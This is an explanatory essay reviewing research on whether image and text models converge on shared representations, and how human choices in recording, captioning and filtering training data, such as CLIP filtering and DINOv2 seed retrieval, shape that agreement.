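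PMI in the record = PMI in the world + log [s(a, b) × s / (s(a) × s(b))].

For cows in pastures the fraction is 1 × 0.6 / (0.75 × 0.7), which is again 8/7.

Selection causes this distortion only when it favours particular combinations. If people kept every cow and only half of the dogs, regardless of where the animals stood, all four PMIs would stay at zero, because PMI already accounts for how common each thing is. An internet with far too many cats is therefore not in itself a problem for the world explanation. When selection does favour combinations, collecting more data in the same way doesn't fix the problem, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the record's PMI.

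Huh and colleagues come close to accepting this. They make their hypothesis conditional on diverse data that lose little information, and they expect larger models to reflect the biases in their data more accurately without exaggerating them. They also allow an "event" to be any variable that indexes observations, even one with no physical meaning. On that reading, the cow example is not an objection, but the derivation is then about the recorded data, and a defender of the data explanation could use it just as well. Landau and Keren point out that Huh and colleagues also connect their hypothesis with convergent realism, the view that successful science gradually uncovers the structure of the world. That connection requires the stronger reading, in which events are part of the physical world.

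Agreement between records that people selected in different ways is better evidence for the world explanation than agreement between photographs and their own captions. In the cow example, if the text network had learned from a complete record and the image network from the picturesque one, the PMI for cows and pastures would have been 0 in the text network and +0.13 in the image network. Even so, photographers and writers may share habits, since a scene worth photographing is often worth writing about.

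### What one modality leaves out

Strictly, the derivation holds only if observations lose no information, and Huh and colleagues accept that real observations lose some. A photograph of a cup doesn't show its back, and the caption "a dog on a beach" fits thousands of photographs. In the invented world, if people write "animal" for both cows and dogs, every caption contains the word. Its PMI with "pasture" and with "road" is then zero, while the +0.13 remains in the images. The two networks therefore learn different associations, and the text network matches the world only because its captions don't distinguish cows from dogs.

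Some information exists in only one modality. Huh and colleagues doubt that language can convey what it is like to watch a total solar eclipse, or that an image can convey "I believe in the freedom of speech". They suggest a more modest version of the hypothesis, in which each model's capacity and the information their inputs share limit how closely two models can align. For photographs and captions, the shared information is roughly what people thought worth mentioning, so the limit depends partly on human choices.

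Researchers disagree about how much of the gap better captions could close. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* that more capable language models still align better with image models, as long as the captions are clean and informative. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) concludes that the two kinds of model share only coarse meaning, and that richer captions do not change this.

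Huh and colleagues also concede that researchers' wish for human-like systems could explain some of the convergence, even if different kinds of intelligence are possible. The argument applies only to systems that have to do many things well. A program that only keeps a car in its lane may do better with a shortcut than with a general picture of reality.

### What has to be shared for models to agree?

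Later theorists have replaced the one-to-one world with other assumptions. Some of these concern the world, but most concern the data or the training.

*Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2026) proves that separately trained networks can learn the same representation up to a rotation. The theorem covers joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), which learn to give the two members of a positive pair similar lists of numbers, while another part of the objective stops them from giving every input the same list. The proof assumes that each modality renders the states of the world in its own way, as pixels or as words, and never renders two states alike. Changing the modality therefore only relabels the states. If the positive pairs in both modalities connect the same states with the same probabilities, the two networks are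 solving the same problem with the states labeled differently. Both will find the same solution as long as the problem has only one, apart from rotations.

The theorem does not require the positive pairs to reflect the structure of the world. If the people who put cups in the same category as hats because both are hollow built the pairs for images and text on that principle, both networks would place cups near hats, and they would agree perfectly. The main assumption is therefore that whoever assembled the two training sets connected the same things.

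The choice of pairs affects how much of what the network learns reflects the world. Balestriero and LeCun recommend "good views", which are two observations of the same scene, such as captions by two different people. "Bad views" are altered copies of a single observation, such as two crops of one photograph. With bad views, the data determine which scenes the network connects, and web captions that share a brand name can connect scenes with nothing else in common.

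To test this, they trained text networks on the captions of 29,000 photographs from Flickr, a photo-sharing site, and compared them with a separately trained image network. For each item, they measured the share of its ten nearest neighbours that two networks have in common, which would average 1% by chance. The average overlap with the image network was 6.2% for the text network that learned from pairs of captions of the same photograph, 4.7% for one that learned from altered copies of single captions, and 4.2% for one that learned to predict the next word.

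Another of their results fits the theorem even better because it contradicts the good-views explanation. DINOv2, an image model trained on crops of single photographs, shared more neighbours with a new image network also trained on crops (14.4%) than with one trained on different frames of the same video (13.2%). The overlap was greater because DINOv2 and the crop-trained network had learned from the same kind of pairs.

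Good views also require somebody to know which texts describe the same scene, which Balestriero and LeCun call their main caveat. On Flickr, people had grouped the captions by photograph. For their larger experiments on web images, a captioning program trained on images paired with text wrote two of the three texts for each image. When they replaced its captions with paraphrases of the original web text, the share of common neighbours fell from 10.7% to 6.0%.

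In *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis*, Ziyin and Chuang (2025) show how the training method can make two networks agree perfectly. They studied deep linear networks, whose trainable layers only multiply and add, and gave two of them the same examples in different input formats. Almost all the solutions that fit such data equally well disagree with one another. But the usual training method, which adjusts a network after each small random batch of examples, biases networks slightly towards particular solutions that all agree. This effect doesn't depend on any of the three pressures that Huh and colleagues proposed. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) also attributes the kinds of agreement that recur between models to the training procedure and the objective.

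Ziyin and Chuang also worked out that a reversible change to the labels would destroy the agreement, as would features that only one network receives. A reversible change to the inputs makes no difference to what these networks learn. In this simple setting, then, how people label cups would matter more than how they record them. When Ziyin and Chuang published the prediction about labels, nobody had confirmed it by experiment.

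Captions matter even more in the theory that Cai, Liu and colleagues (2025) present in *On the Value of Cross-Modal Misalignment in Multimodal Representation Learning*, which concerns networks that learn from images and captions together, as CLIP does. They assume that images show every relevant property of a scene, while captions omit some properties and get others wrong. For an idealised training objective, they prove that the network represents only the properties that captions neither omit nor distort. If captions describe a cat's shape, never mention its size and sometimes get its colour wrong, the network learns only shape, even though every photograph shows all three. Under these assumptions about the data, the theorem strongly supports the data explanation.

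Theories that put a hidden cause behind the data are harder to classify. In *A theory of platonic representations in language models*, Doshi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) invented pairs of languages that shared abstract structure but differed in vocabulary and surface rules. Networks that had each learned only one language of a pair represented a sentence and its translation similarly in their middle layers, and more similarly when the languages shared more structure. Doshi and colleagues suggest that a picture and its caption are related in the same way. They assume that a shared structure gives rise to the data, but that structure could consist of facts about the world or of ways of thinking that people share.

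Language models arrange the months in a circle, and the cause is clearer in this case. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) traces the circle to the text, where how often two months appear together depends on how far apart they are in the year. The proof is for word embeddings, whose geometry follows a table of co-occurrences close to pointwise mutual information (PMI), but its predictions also match large language models.

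They then removed all co-occurrences of two months from the statistics, and the circle largely survived in the word embeddings because the time of year also affects many other words, presumably including "snow" and "harvest". Selection changes the associations between particular things, as with the cows, but it can't easily remove the traces that a cause leaves throughout the record. The formal assumptions are about text, but the seasons behind them are part of the world, although people chose to divide the year into twelve months.

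Bangachev and colleagues come closest to an assumption about the world. They propose that models agree because objects have attributes. A cow is an animal, has four legs and has horns. A goat shares all three attributes, a dog two and a truck none. A model represents each object as a weighted sum of its attributes, plus some noise. An object's attributes depend only on the object, but their weights depend on the training data, the objective and the network. Models should therefore agree on an object's close neighbours, which share many of its attributes, but may disagree about exact distances. Gröger and colleagues found this pattern.

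To test the account, Bangachev and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders to 30 representations from image, text and multimodal models. These networks rewrite a representation as a combination of a few features from a long list. In most comparisons, the rewritten versions shared more neighbours than the originals did, especially when one model took images and the other took text.

This account gives some support to the world explanation, because cows have horns whether or not anybody photographs them. But a cow has countless attributes, and the features in the test came from models that had learned from human data, so people may have determined which attributes appeared often enough to become features. Human choices could also affect the weights. For example, a collection with many photos of picturesque pastures could give grass a large weight in the concept of a cow.

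Bangachev and colleagues also found that text models agree less about rare words than about common ones. This fits the data explanation, since people write less about some things than about others. But disagreement grew roughly in proportion to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as ordinary sampling error does. This suggests that the models had seen too few examples of the rare words, and might agree about them too if they saw more.

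## How closely do image and text models agree?

Theory gives reasons for image and text models to agree, but it does not say how closely they agree in practice. Researchers usually measure this with the mutual nearest-neighbour score, the average share of an item's closest neighbours that two models have in common. They start from a set of captioned pictures. The image model finds the closest pictures to each picture, the text model finds the closest captions to each caption, and the score records how far the two sets of neighbours overlap. For n captioned pictures and k neighbours,

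score = (1/n) Σᵢ |Aₖ(i) ∩ Bₖ(i)| / k,

where Aₖ(i) is the set of item i's k nearest neighbours in one model and Bₖ(i) is the corresponding set in the other. A score of 1 means that the neighbours are always the same. Two unrelated models would score about k/n on average (strictly k/(n − 1), because an item can't be its own neighbour).

The score depends heavily on k. Networks A and B, which described a cup, a truck, a mouse and a horse, agree on every object's closest neighbour, so they score 1 at k = 1. At k = 2 they score only 0.5, below the 0.67 expected by chance. This is because the second closest object to the cup is the mouse in A and the horse in B. At k = 3 they score 1 again, but only because every object is then a neighbour of every other.

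Huh and colleagues used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia and compared ten neighbours for each, which makes the chance level about 0.01. Agreement rose roughly linearly with how well the language model predicted ordinary web text and reached 0.16, meaning that an image model and a text model shared fewer than two of every ten neighbours on average. They left open whether 0.16 was strong agreement obscured by noise or weak agreement with major differences left to explain.

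### Correcting for the size of the networks

More capable language models also tend to be larger, and size alone can raise some scores. Gröger and colleagues point out that longer lists inflate CKA, and that having more layers can also raise scores. Nobody knows in advance which layer of an image model corresponds to which layer of a text model, so researchers usually compare every layer of one with every layer of the other and report the highest score. Two models with 24 and 32 layers give 768 comparisons. The highest of 768 noisy scores will usually be higher than the highest of 100, even if the models have nothing in common.

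Their correction compares each score with what the same procedure produces when the captions are wrong.

1. Find the highest score over all pairs of layers, with each picture matched to its own caption.
2. Shuffle the captions among the pictures, keeping the same shuffle for every layer, and find the highest score again. Repeat this many times.
3. Take the threshold that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed. The corrected score is (original − threshold) / (1 − threshold), or zero if the original falls below the threshold.

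Gröger and colleagues applied this correction to 204 pairs of image and language models from the original study. The correlation between CKA and the language models' ability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for the nearest-neighbour score stayed near 0.85. They therefore proposed an "Aristotelian" hypothesis that models converge on which items are neighbours but not on the overall layout.

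The correction rules out agreement by chance, but it doesn't show where the remaining agreement comes from. Shuffling breaks every connection between a picture and its caption, whether that connection comes from what the picture shows or from how people describe such pictures.

### From a thousand pictures to fifteen million

Two models can agree on a picture's closest match because a small collection offers few alternatives. Among only 1,024 pictures, the closest match to a photograph of a car may be a photograph of a lorry. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke and colleagues kept the original pictures and captions but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. For the image model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA, the agreement score at ten neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 pairs to 0.008 among 15 million. At one neighbour, it fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

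Some decline is unsurprising, since finding the ten closest of 15 million pictures is a much finer test than finding the ten closest of a thousand. In a large collection, the image model might match a car with another in the same pose, while the text model matches its caption with one that names the same make. But scores fell much less for pairs of models that took the same kind of input. Two language models, or two image models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the large collections.

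Agreement between image and text models did hold steady when Koepke and colleagues always compared the closest 1% of the collection, however large it was. Among 15 million pictures, that is 150,000 neighbours, too many to pick out a particular kind of car rather than a broad category such as vehicles. The "local" agreement that survived Gröger and colleagues' correction was also measured on about 1% of the collection (ten neighbours out of 1,024), so it was agreement about fairly broad groups.

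The link between language ability and agreement was similarly limited. Better language models no longer agreed more with DINOv2 about the ten closest neighbours among a million pictures, though they still did about the closest 1%. Koepke and colleagues also tested newer language models on the original 1,024 pairs. When they measured ability with tests of reasoning and knowledge, agreement with DINOv2 levelled out among the newer models. With tests closer to ordinary text prediction, the upward trend partly continued.

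Short captions could explain the missing detail, since a text model can't represent details that the captions leave out. To test this, Koepke and colleagues used Google's Gemini to write captions of up to 500 words for photographs in ImageNet, a large collection that people sorted into categories. Longer captions improved agreement only up to 100 to 250 words. Measured by CKA, agreement between image and text models was then 83% to 92% of that between two image models. Measured by RSA, which compares the whole ordering, it was only 51% to 58%.

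Image and text models agree more on their strongest directions of variation than on the weaker ones. With only the three strongest directions kept in each model, the RSA score between image and text models was 0.75, and it fell to 0.55 as the others were added back. The weaker directions weren't just noise, because models of the same modality agreed on them. This suggests that image models share one way of arranging fine detail and text models share another.

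However, image and text models also partly agree on finer distinctions. When Koepke and colleagues compared only photographs from the same ImageNet category, the RSA score between image and text models was still 77% to 85% of the score between two image models. The caption test is also limited because Gemini learned largely from human writing. Its longer captions may have added more of what people usually mention without adding the details that image models use.

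*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (He, Trott and Khosla, 2025) examined what the shared part depends on by measuring how well a simple linear formula could predict one model's lists from the other's. Turning the photographs grey or rotating them by 15 degrees did not notably reduce agreement. Removing the background reduced it, and removing the objects reduced it further. Scrambling the words of the captions also made the text model's lists much harder to predict from the image model's.

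This suggests that the models share information about what is in a scene and how its parts relate, rather than about its surface appearance. But the insensitivity to colour may partly come from how the image models were trained. DINOv2 learns to ignore many changes in appearance because it is trained on altered copies of the same picture.

Agreement also rose when He and colleagues averaged the text model's lists for several captions of the same photograph, and it kept rising up to about ten captions. Averaging removes the quirks of individual captions and keeps what they have in common, which could be the content of the scene or the caption writers' shared habit of noticing the same things.

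### Replies to the sceptical results

Herbst and colleagues tested whether newer language models had stopped following the trend or whether poor captions had hidden it. They compared 21 language models with the image model DINOv3 and measured the language models' ability with MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. On short, noisy Wikipedia captions, ability and agreement correlated at 0.46. On detailed, human-written captions from the DOCCI dataset, the correlation was 0.66. It was still 0.59 after a language model had cut those captions to a tenth of their length, so the captions' quality mattered more than their length.

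These results restore the trend but don't establish fine agreement, because Herbst and colleagues also used ten neighbours among only 1,024 pictures. They do make the scores easier to interpret. On two datasets with good captions, separately trained image and text models scored above 0.3, higher than CLIP's image and text halves, which were trained together. Models of the same modality scored about 0.5 when compared with each other. The part that image and text models shared was small, fitting into about 100 dimensions of language models that use lists of 1,536 to 5,120 numbers.

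Another reply concerns what models do with their representations. Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, gave each word a direction inside a model: the change to the model's internal list that most increases its tendency to produce that word. They calculated it as

v = Jᵀu,

where u is the list that the model uses to score the word at its output. J is a table of how strongly each number in the final layer responds to each number in an earlier one, averaged over many inputs.

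Murphy and Brostow then looked for a rotation that would turn one model's word directions into another's. A rotation doesn't change the angles between directions, so it can succeed only if the two models arrange the words in much the same way. They fitted the rotation on 1,446 words and tested it on others. In one test, they took the direction from "dog" to "elephant" in Llama 3.1, which was trained only on text, rotated it, and added it to the part of Qwen3-VL that processes images. Qwen3-VL then output "elephant" when given a photograph of a dog.

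Murphy and Brostow could also confine the change to part of a picture. When they showed Qwen3-VL two objects side by side and altered only one half, the model named the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests. It did so in 0.05% of tests without any alteration, and never with a rotation fitted on mismatched words. This is stronger evidence than a similarity score because it shows that the second model can use what the rotation transfers.

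This agreement is weaker evidence about where the shared arrangement comes from. Qwen3-VL learned from images paired with text, so people's descriptions had already connected its pictures to words. Rotated word vectors from GloVe, an older method that only counts which words occur near each other, succeeded in 51% of tests on whole images, compared with 87% for the language models' directions. Counts of nearby words therefore capture a good part of the arrangement, but not all of it.

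Murphy and Brostow also tested 19 image classifiers that had never received text. A language model's direction for a category raised that category's odds in the classifier about twentyfold relative to the other categories. On a logarithmic scale, that was 23% of the effect of the classifier's own direction, and the reverse transfer, from classifier to language model, reached 20%. Two-thirds of the increase also went to closely related categories, which again suggests agreement on broad groups. People had still shaped what these classifiers learned by choosing the 1,000 ImageNet categories and sorting the photographs into them.

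The rotation did not work for DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learned without captions or labels. The data explanation would predict this if shared word directions depend on human categories. But the failure may come from the method, which traces a model's outputs back through its layers. These two models have no outputs for named categories, so Murphy and Brostow had to attach a simple classifier. Other measures, including the nearest-neighbour score, do show agreement between DINOv2 and language models.

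Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) argued in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities* that earlier studies had measured the wrong thing. Models might agree on the direction from "cat" to "dog" even if they place both at different positions, just as two maps of a city can put the station and the museum at different points on the page and still show the same direction from one to the other. Shang and colleagues compared 25 image models and 19 language models.

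1. Reduce each model's lists to the same length, usually 500 numbers, and rescale them so that no direction dominates.
2. Fit one rotation (reflections allowed) between the two models, using 10,000 matched items.
3. Take two new items, subtract one's list from the other's in each model, and measure the angle between the two results. The score is the cosine of that angle, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for directions at right angles.

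For concepts such as "dog", agreement between image and text models averaged 0.49, compared with near zero for untrained networks. Image and text models still agreed less with each other than models of the same modality did, which was also true for shared neighbours.

| Measure | Image model and text model | Two image models | Two text models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours in common, 10 of 1,024, best layers (Herbst and colleagues) | 0.14 | 0.54 | about 0.5 |
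| Directions between single items (Shang and colleagues) | 0.31 | 0.45 | 0.73 |
| Directions between concepts (Shang and colleagues) | 0.49 | 0.73 | 0.91 |

The rows use different measures, so only the comparisons within a row are meaningful.

Shang and colleagues conclude that models converge on a shared reality. But they did not calculate the nearest-neighbour score, so they have not shown that models agree on directions where they disagree on neighbours. Their higher score for concepts comes from averaging all the members of a category, which removes much of the fine detail where Koepke and colleagues found disagreement. The categories came from ImageNet, so people chose which differences the averaging removed.

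### What else could make the models agree?

Like the odd-one-out results, broad agreement between image and text models doesn't favour either explanation, because both predict it. Koepke and colleagues think overlapping internet data alone should lead us to expect agreement on broad categories.

The lack of fine agreement is also hard to interpret. It counts against the strongest form of the Platonic hypothesis, according to which the kind of input should matter less and less. A defender of the world explanation can reply that pictures and captions contain different information. In a related defence, Balestriero and LeCun argue that the models' training pairs do not connect the same states of the world.

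Shared architecture could also explain the agreement. Usama and Chang found that untrained language models are more alike than trained ones, and conclude that training pushes models apart from a similar starting point. Murphy and Brostow found a milder version of the problem. When they replaced the inner layers of language models with random ones but kept the trained word lists at the output, the similarity of word directions between models fell only from 0.78 to 0.57.

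This is a serious problem for comparing two language models, but less so for comparing image and text models. Two untrained language models receive the same sentences, and if their designs are similar, they will probably preserve many of the same similarities between those sentences. A photograph consists of pixels and its caption of words, so they have no such resemblance to preserve. The near-zero scores that Shang and colleagues found for untrained networks also count against architecture as the main cause. Their rescaling step may have affected those scores, though, because CKA gives much more weight to a few dominant directions.

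Overlapping training data are harder to rule out as an explanation. Usama and Chang cite evidence from Li, Vu and colleagues that models become more alike when their training datasets and tasks overlap. Shang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their language models learned from much the same web pages, books and Wikipedia articles, and that image models trained on captioned web pictures also share many sources. But they give three reasons to think this overlap isn't the whole explanation: image and text models have little training data directly in common, models with quite different training collections still agree, and untrained networks do not.

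The untrained networks show only that the agreement is learned, and it could be learned from the world or from human choices. The other two reasons are convincing only if overlap means having the same files, and two collections can share human choices without sharing a file, for example if photographers and writers both favoured cows in pastures. Shang and colleagues concede that separating shared training data from shared world structure "remains an open question".

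Their results make one version of the data explanation less likely, that image models agree with language models only because they learned from captions. DINO, which learned without captions, scored 0.306 with Llama 3, and CLIP, which learned with them, scored 0.311. Huh and colleagues had found that CLIP agreed more with language models than other image models did, using the nearest-neighbour measure. Captions may therefore increase some kinds of agreement without being necessary for it. People still influenced what DINO models learn from, because developers selected the images.

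He and colleagues also could not separate the effect of training method from that of data when they compared image models with different training. A larger training set improved agreement with language models for one method and reduced it for another.

Models may also agree mainly on whatever is easiest to learn. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network trained to report two features of its input: an easy one that followed from a weighted sum of the inputs, and a hard one that depended on complicated combinations of them. The network learned both perfectly, but the easy feature accounted for more than half of the variation in its internal lists of numbers, and the hard feature for only about 5%.

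This distorted comparisons between networks. A network that had learned both features looked very similar under RSA to one that had learned only the easy feature, and very different from one that had learned only the hard feature. Networks trained only on the hard feature did not look particularly similar to one another, although they all computed the same thing.

Part of the reason is that networks tend to learn easy features first, and features learned early take up more of the representation. Networks can also compute some hard features in several equally good ways. For example, a network can detect whether exactly one of two switches is on through different intermediate steps, which produce different similarities between inputs.

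If large models behave in the same way, a high agreement score between image and text models might mean only that both separate animals from vehicles, which nearly any learning method would do. Low agreement on fine detail would be just as hard to interpret, because two models could learn the same details and store them differently. Lampinen and colleagues found that features common in the training data also take up more of the representation. The broad distinctions that models agree on could therefore be prominent because they are easy to learn from the world, or because people recorded them so often.

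## How does the choice of what to record and keep shape object concepts?

How often cups appear in a network's training data, and from which angles, depends on what people choose to record and keep. Someone decides that a cup is worth photographing, frames it and posts the picture, and a filter then keeps or drops it. Researchers have measured an effect at each step, and the effects vary widely in size.

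### How photographers frame objects

Most photographs of a chair show it upright, from the front and in a room. *ObjectNet* (Barbu, Mayo and colleagues, 2019) tested how much image classifiers depend on such typical views and settings. Online workers photographed objects in their own homes, following randomly chosen instructions on how to turn the object, where to put it and where to hold the camera. The resulting 50,000 photographs cover 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet categories.

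On the categories that ObjectNet shares with ImageNet, the performance of networks trained on ImageNet dropped by 40–45%. Further training on ObjectNet pictures helped only a little. The objects were still mostly in the middle of the picture with nothing in front of them, so the test did little to measure how much the networks depend on that kind of framing.

Some of the drop comes from clutter in the test images. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020), a reanalysis, criticizes the test for making networks name one object in a scene that contained several, and *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) adds that ImageNet's pictures are less cluttered. *Objaverse* (2022), which introduced a large collection of 3D models, describes a test that showed each object alone on a plain background from 12 random angles. CLIP models did much worse when judged on one random view than when a correct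 answer on any of the 12 counted as a success. However, 12 tries make a lucky answer more likely, and people would also struggle with some views, such as a cup seen from directly below.

Random photographs are also not a neutral standard. Chairs stand on their legs because of gravity and because people sit on them, whether or not anyone takes a picture. ObjectNet removed some of these real regularities along with photographers' habits, so we can't tell from the drop in accuracy which of the two the networks had relied on. The drop does show that their concept of a chair was tied to its usual pose and setting as well as its shape.

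Newer networks do better. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) reports scores of 72.8% on ObjectNet and 87.2% on ImageNet from short training runs for the image model of the same name. The two scores are not strictly comparable, partly because researchers usually report ObjectNet results on a reduced set of classes (*Perception Encoder*, 2025). But the gap of about 14 points suggests that newer networks still depend on standard views, though less than older ones did.

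Some models' representations of a picture also carry traces of the camera that took it. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (Ramos, Stojnić et al., 2025) compares Flickr photographs taken with smartphones to those taken with other cameras. In CLIP, 70% of a picture's ten nearest neighbours came from the same type of camera, compared with 54% in DINOv2. Chance would be 50% if both types were equally common. People may photograph different things with their phones, which could explain part of this. But even with 95% of each picture covered, CLIP and similar models could still identify the camera's manufacturer more than 20% of the time, against 11% by chance.

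These traces can affect the nearest-neighbour scores used to test convergence. Captions rarely mention the camera, so the traces probably lower the agreement between image and text models. But two image models could agree partly because both retain the traces.

### Whose objects get photographed and posted

Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, used a language model to infer from captions which countries pictures came from. The pictures were from three English-language web collections and showed 20 common things, such as houses, roads and kitchens. More than half of the captions gave no location. Among the pictures whose captions did, 48% came from the United States, the United Kingdom and Canada, 3.8% from all of Africa and 1.8% from all of South America. A country's share of these pictures correlated at 0.82 with the size of its economy.

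Rich countries have more cars and hotels, so some of this imbalance could reflect the world. Basu and colleagues therefore compared the pictures with real-world statistics for eight of the 20 things. In the English part of LAION, a collection of billions of captioned web images, 47% of countries had less than two-thirds of the share of car pictures expected from those statistics. The figure for houses was 48%.

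Having too few pictures from Malawi matters because beds and kitchens don't look the same everywhere. In Dollar Street, a collection of 38,479 photographs from homes in 63 countries, people sleep on beds, woven charpais or straw mats, and one household in Malawi with an income of $84 a month cleans teeth with charcoal. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, searched the category lists of seven image datasets for the 100 objects, such as calabashes and earthen pots, that appeared least often in their relabelled version of Dollar Street. ImageNet's list of 1,000 categories had 8 of them, and Open Images, with nearly 20,000 categories, had 61. Thirty-four were on none of the seven lists.

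CLIP also matches photographs from poorer homes less well with Dollar Street's labels. Part of that gap comes from the labels, because the collection labels clay pots and cooler boxes "refrigerator", and a weak match between a clay pot and that word is reasonable. When Nwatu and colleagues described what each object is for instead of naming it, the gap between rich and poor homes shrank by a median of 6 percentage points.

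Better models have not closed the accuracy gap between images from richer and poorer homes. *STAMP* (2026) reports results on 1,600 Dollar Street images from homes with incomes between $210 and $1,841 a month. The models its method ranked highest were more accurate for every income group, but the improvement in percentage points was larger for richer homes.

People also choose what to show of each country. Norway appears more often than Mexico in the English part of LAION, but its pictures are less varied, and Basu and colleagues found that they mostly show mountains, scenic views and bridges. Like keeping pictures of cows in pastures, this selection favours a particular combination of subject and setting. But Norway is mountainous, and we can't tell from the captions how much of the association comes from the landscape and how much from what visitors choose to photograph.

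### Filters that judge pictures by their captions

Most of what people post never reaches a training set. The most common filter for web collections of images with text is another model. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (Saleknia and Sabokrou, 2026) notes that the makers of both LAION and DataComp, another large web collection, used CLIP to select images that match their captions. The filter keeps a pair if the lists of numbers CLIP produces for the picture and the caption are similar enough. A good photograph of a cup captioned "breakfast with Anna" may well fail, while a shop's picture captioned "white ceramic cup" passes.

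This filter scores combinations of pictures and words, so it can change the associations in the data as well as how common each thing is. It also favours what CLIP has already learned to recognise from web images and captions. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, found that such filters usually improve performance but may reduce the cultural diversity of the data.

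Another method uses a list of words. *The Benefits of Balance* (2024) explains that the makers of the original CLIP dataset, and of an open reproduction called MetaCLIP, matched captions against a list of keywords and then evened out how often each keyword appeared. *MicroCLIP* (2026), which applies MetaCLIP's rule to microscope images, gives the probability of keeping an item as

p = min(1, cap / count),

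where the count is the number of items of that kind. With MicroCLIP's cap of 5,000, a kind with 50,000 items keeps a tenth of them and a kind with 3,000 keeps them all.

Evening out the counts can distort associations, even those measured by PMI, which already allows for how common things are, because captions often contain several keywords. Suppose that "cup" and "table" each have a 10% chance of being selected, that the rarer "samovar" is always selected, and that a caption survives if any of its keywords is selected. Then every picture of a cup with a samovar survives, but only 19% of the pictures of a cup on a table do (1 − 0.9 × 0.9). Samovars would therefore appear in a far larger share of the cup pictures than they did in the original collection.

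### How "label-free" models got their images

DINOv2 and DINOv3 learn from images without captions or labels, which is why researchers often use them to represent vision in tests of convergence. But their developers used human-made categories to choose the images. *DINOv2* (Oquab, Darcet and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure.

1. Collect images from web pages, and remove unsafe pictures and duplicates. This left 1.2 billion images, from which a further check removed near-duplicates.
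2. Choose "seed" collections that people have already assembled. These included ImageNet-1k, the usual version with 1,000 categories, the much larger ImageNet-22k, a collection of landmarks, and several sets of finely divided categories.
3. Represent every image with a network that has learned from ImageNet-22k, though without its labels.
4. For each picture in a large seed collection, keep the most similar web images, typically four. For a small one, sample from the groups of web images that its pictures fall into.

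The final set had 142 million images, less than an eighth as many as the 1.2 billion web images considered. The selection used no labels, but a web image was included because it resembled an image in a collection that people had built. ImageNet, one of these collections, was built around a list of categories. An unusual object that resembled nothing in the collections had little chance of being included.

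DINOv3 started from about 17 billion images in public Instagram posts. Siméoni and colleagues grouped these by similarity, using DINOv2's representations, and sampled evenly across the groups to get 1.69 billion images. They added a second set of images similar to those in seed collections, as for DINOv2, and a third set of existing datasets. ImageNet-1k alone filled 10% of the training batches. It has only about 1.28 million images, so each was used in training at least 140 times as often as the average image from the other sets.

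Later developers have kept this approach. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) describes a set of 161 million images, about 143 million of which were found by retrieval. *SigLino* (2025) describes a set balanced by grouping images, as for DINOv3, but drawn from LAION and a similar collection. Captions therefore helped determine which images a model could learn from, even when its training included no captions.

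Siméoni and colleagues tested how much this selection matters by training the same kind of network on four versions of the data and evaluating each network on several tasks. The first column below shows how often an ImageNet picture's nearest neighbours give the right category, which roughly measures whether the network groups objects as people do. iNaturalist is a collection of photographs of plant and animal species.

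| Training images | ImageNet, by neighbours | ObjectNet | iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected pool | 80.1% | 70.3% | 70.1% |
| Sampled evenly across groups | 79.4% | 72.3% | 81.3% |
| Retrieved by similarity to seeds | 84.0% | 70.7% | 86.0% |
| Final mixture | 84.6% | 72.8% | 87.0% |

Retrieval raised the ImageNet score by 4 points and the species score by 16, but hardly changed the score on ObjectNet, whose photographs depart from the usual ways of photographing objects. Selecting pictures that resemble a benchmark mostly improves results on that benchmark and similar ones.

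The top row supports the world explanation. A network that learned from the unselected pool still placed ImageNet's objects near others of the same category about 80% of the time, so most of that grouping doesn't depend on the seeds. Telling species apart depended much more on selection. But even the unselected pool consists of pictures that people framed and thought worth posting on Instagram, so this comparison only tests the effect of keeping images, not of recording them. It also measured classification, and selection could affect agreement with language models differently.

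### Can a network tell where an image came from?

In 2011, Torralba and Efros found that even a simple classifier could tell which of 12 image datasets a picture came from, with accuracy well above chance. If the datasets were all fair samples of the visual world, it could not have done better than chance. They also found that a classifier trained to recognise cars in one dataset might do badly on the cars in another.

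Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test with three much larger collections: YFCC, from Flickr; Conceptual Captions, from the wider internet; and DataComp. A network identified the source of 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine-learning researchers, who could browse as many examples as they liked, identified the source 45.4% of the time. When Liu and He instead sampled three "datasets" at random from one collection, the network did no better than guessing on new pictures.

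However, the network may have told the collections apart by traces of resizing rather than by content. Saleknia and Sabokrou noticed that the collections contain pictures of different sizes, and that scaling a picture to a standard size leaves faint traces. They made 1,000 meaningless textures at 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, and three networks assigned between 75% and 83% of them to DataComp. Networks that saw only the distortions from resizing, with the picture itself subtracted, were slightly better at identifying the collection than networks that saw the pictures.

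To measure content alone, Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted pictures into three groups using DINOv2's representations, without using information about which dataset each picture came from. The groups matched the source datasets for 47% of pictures. Among the pictures that matched, Conceptual Captions had more people, clothing and interiors, DataComp had more product shots and graphics, and YFCC had more landscapes, streets and vehicles.

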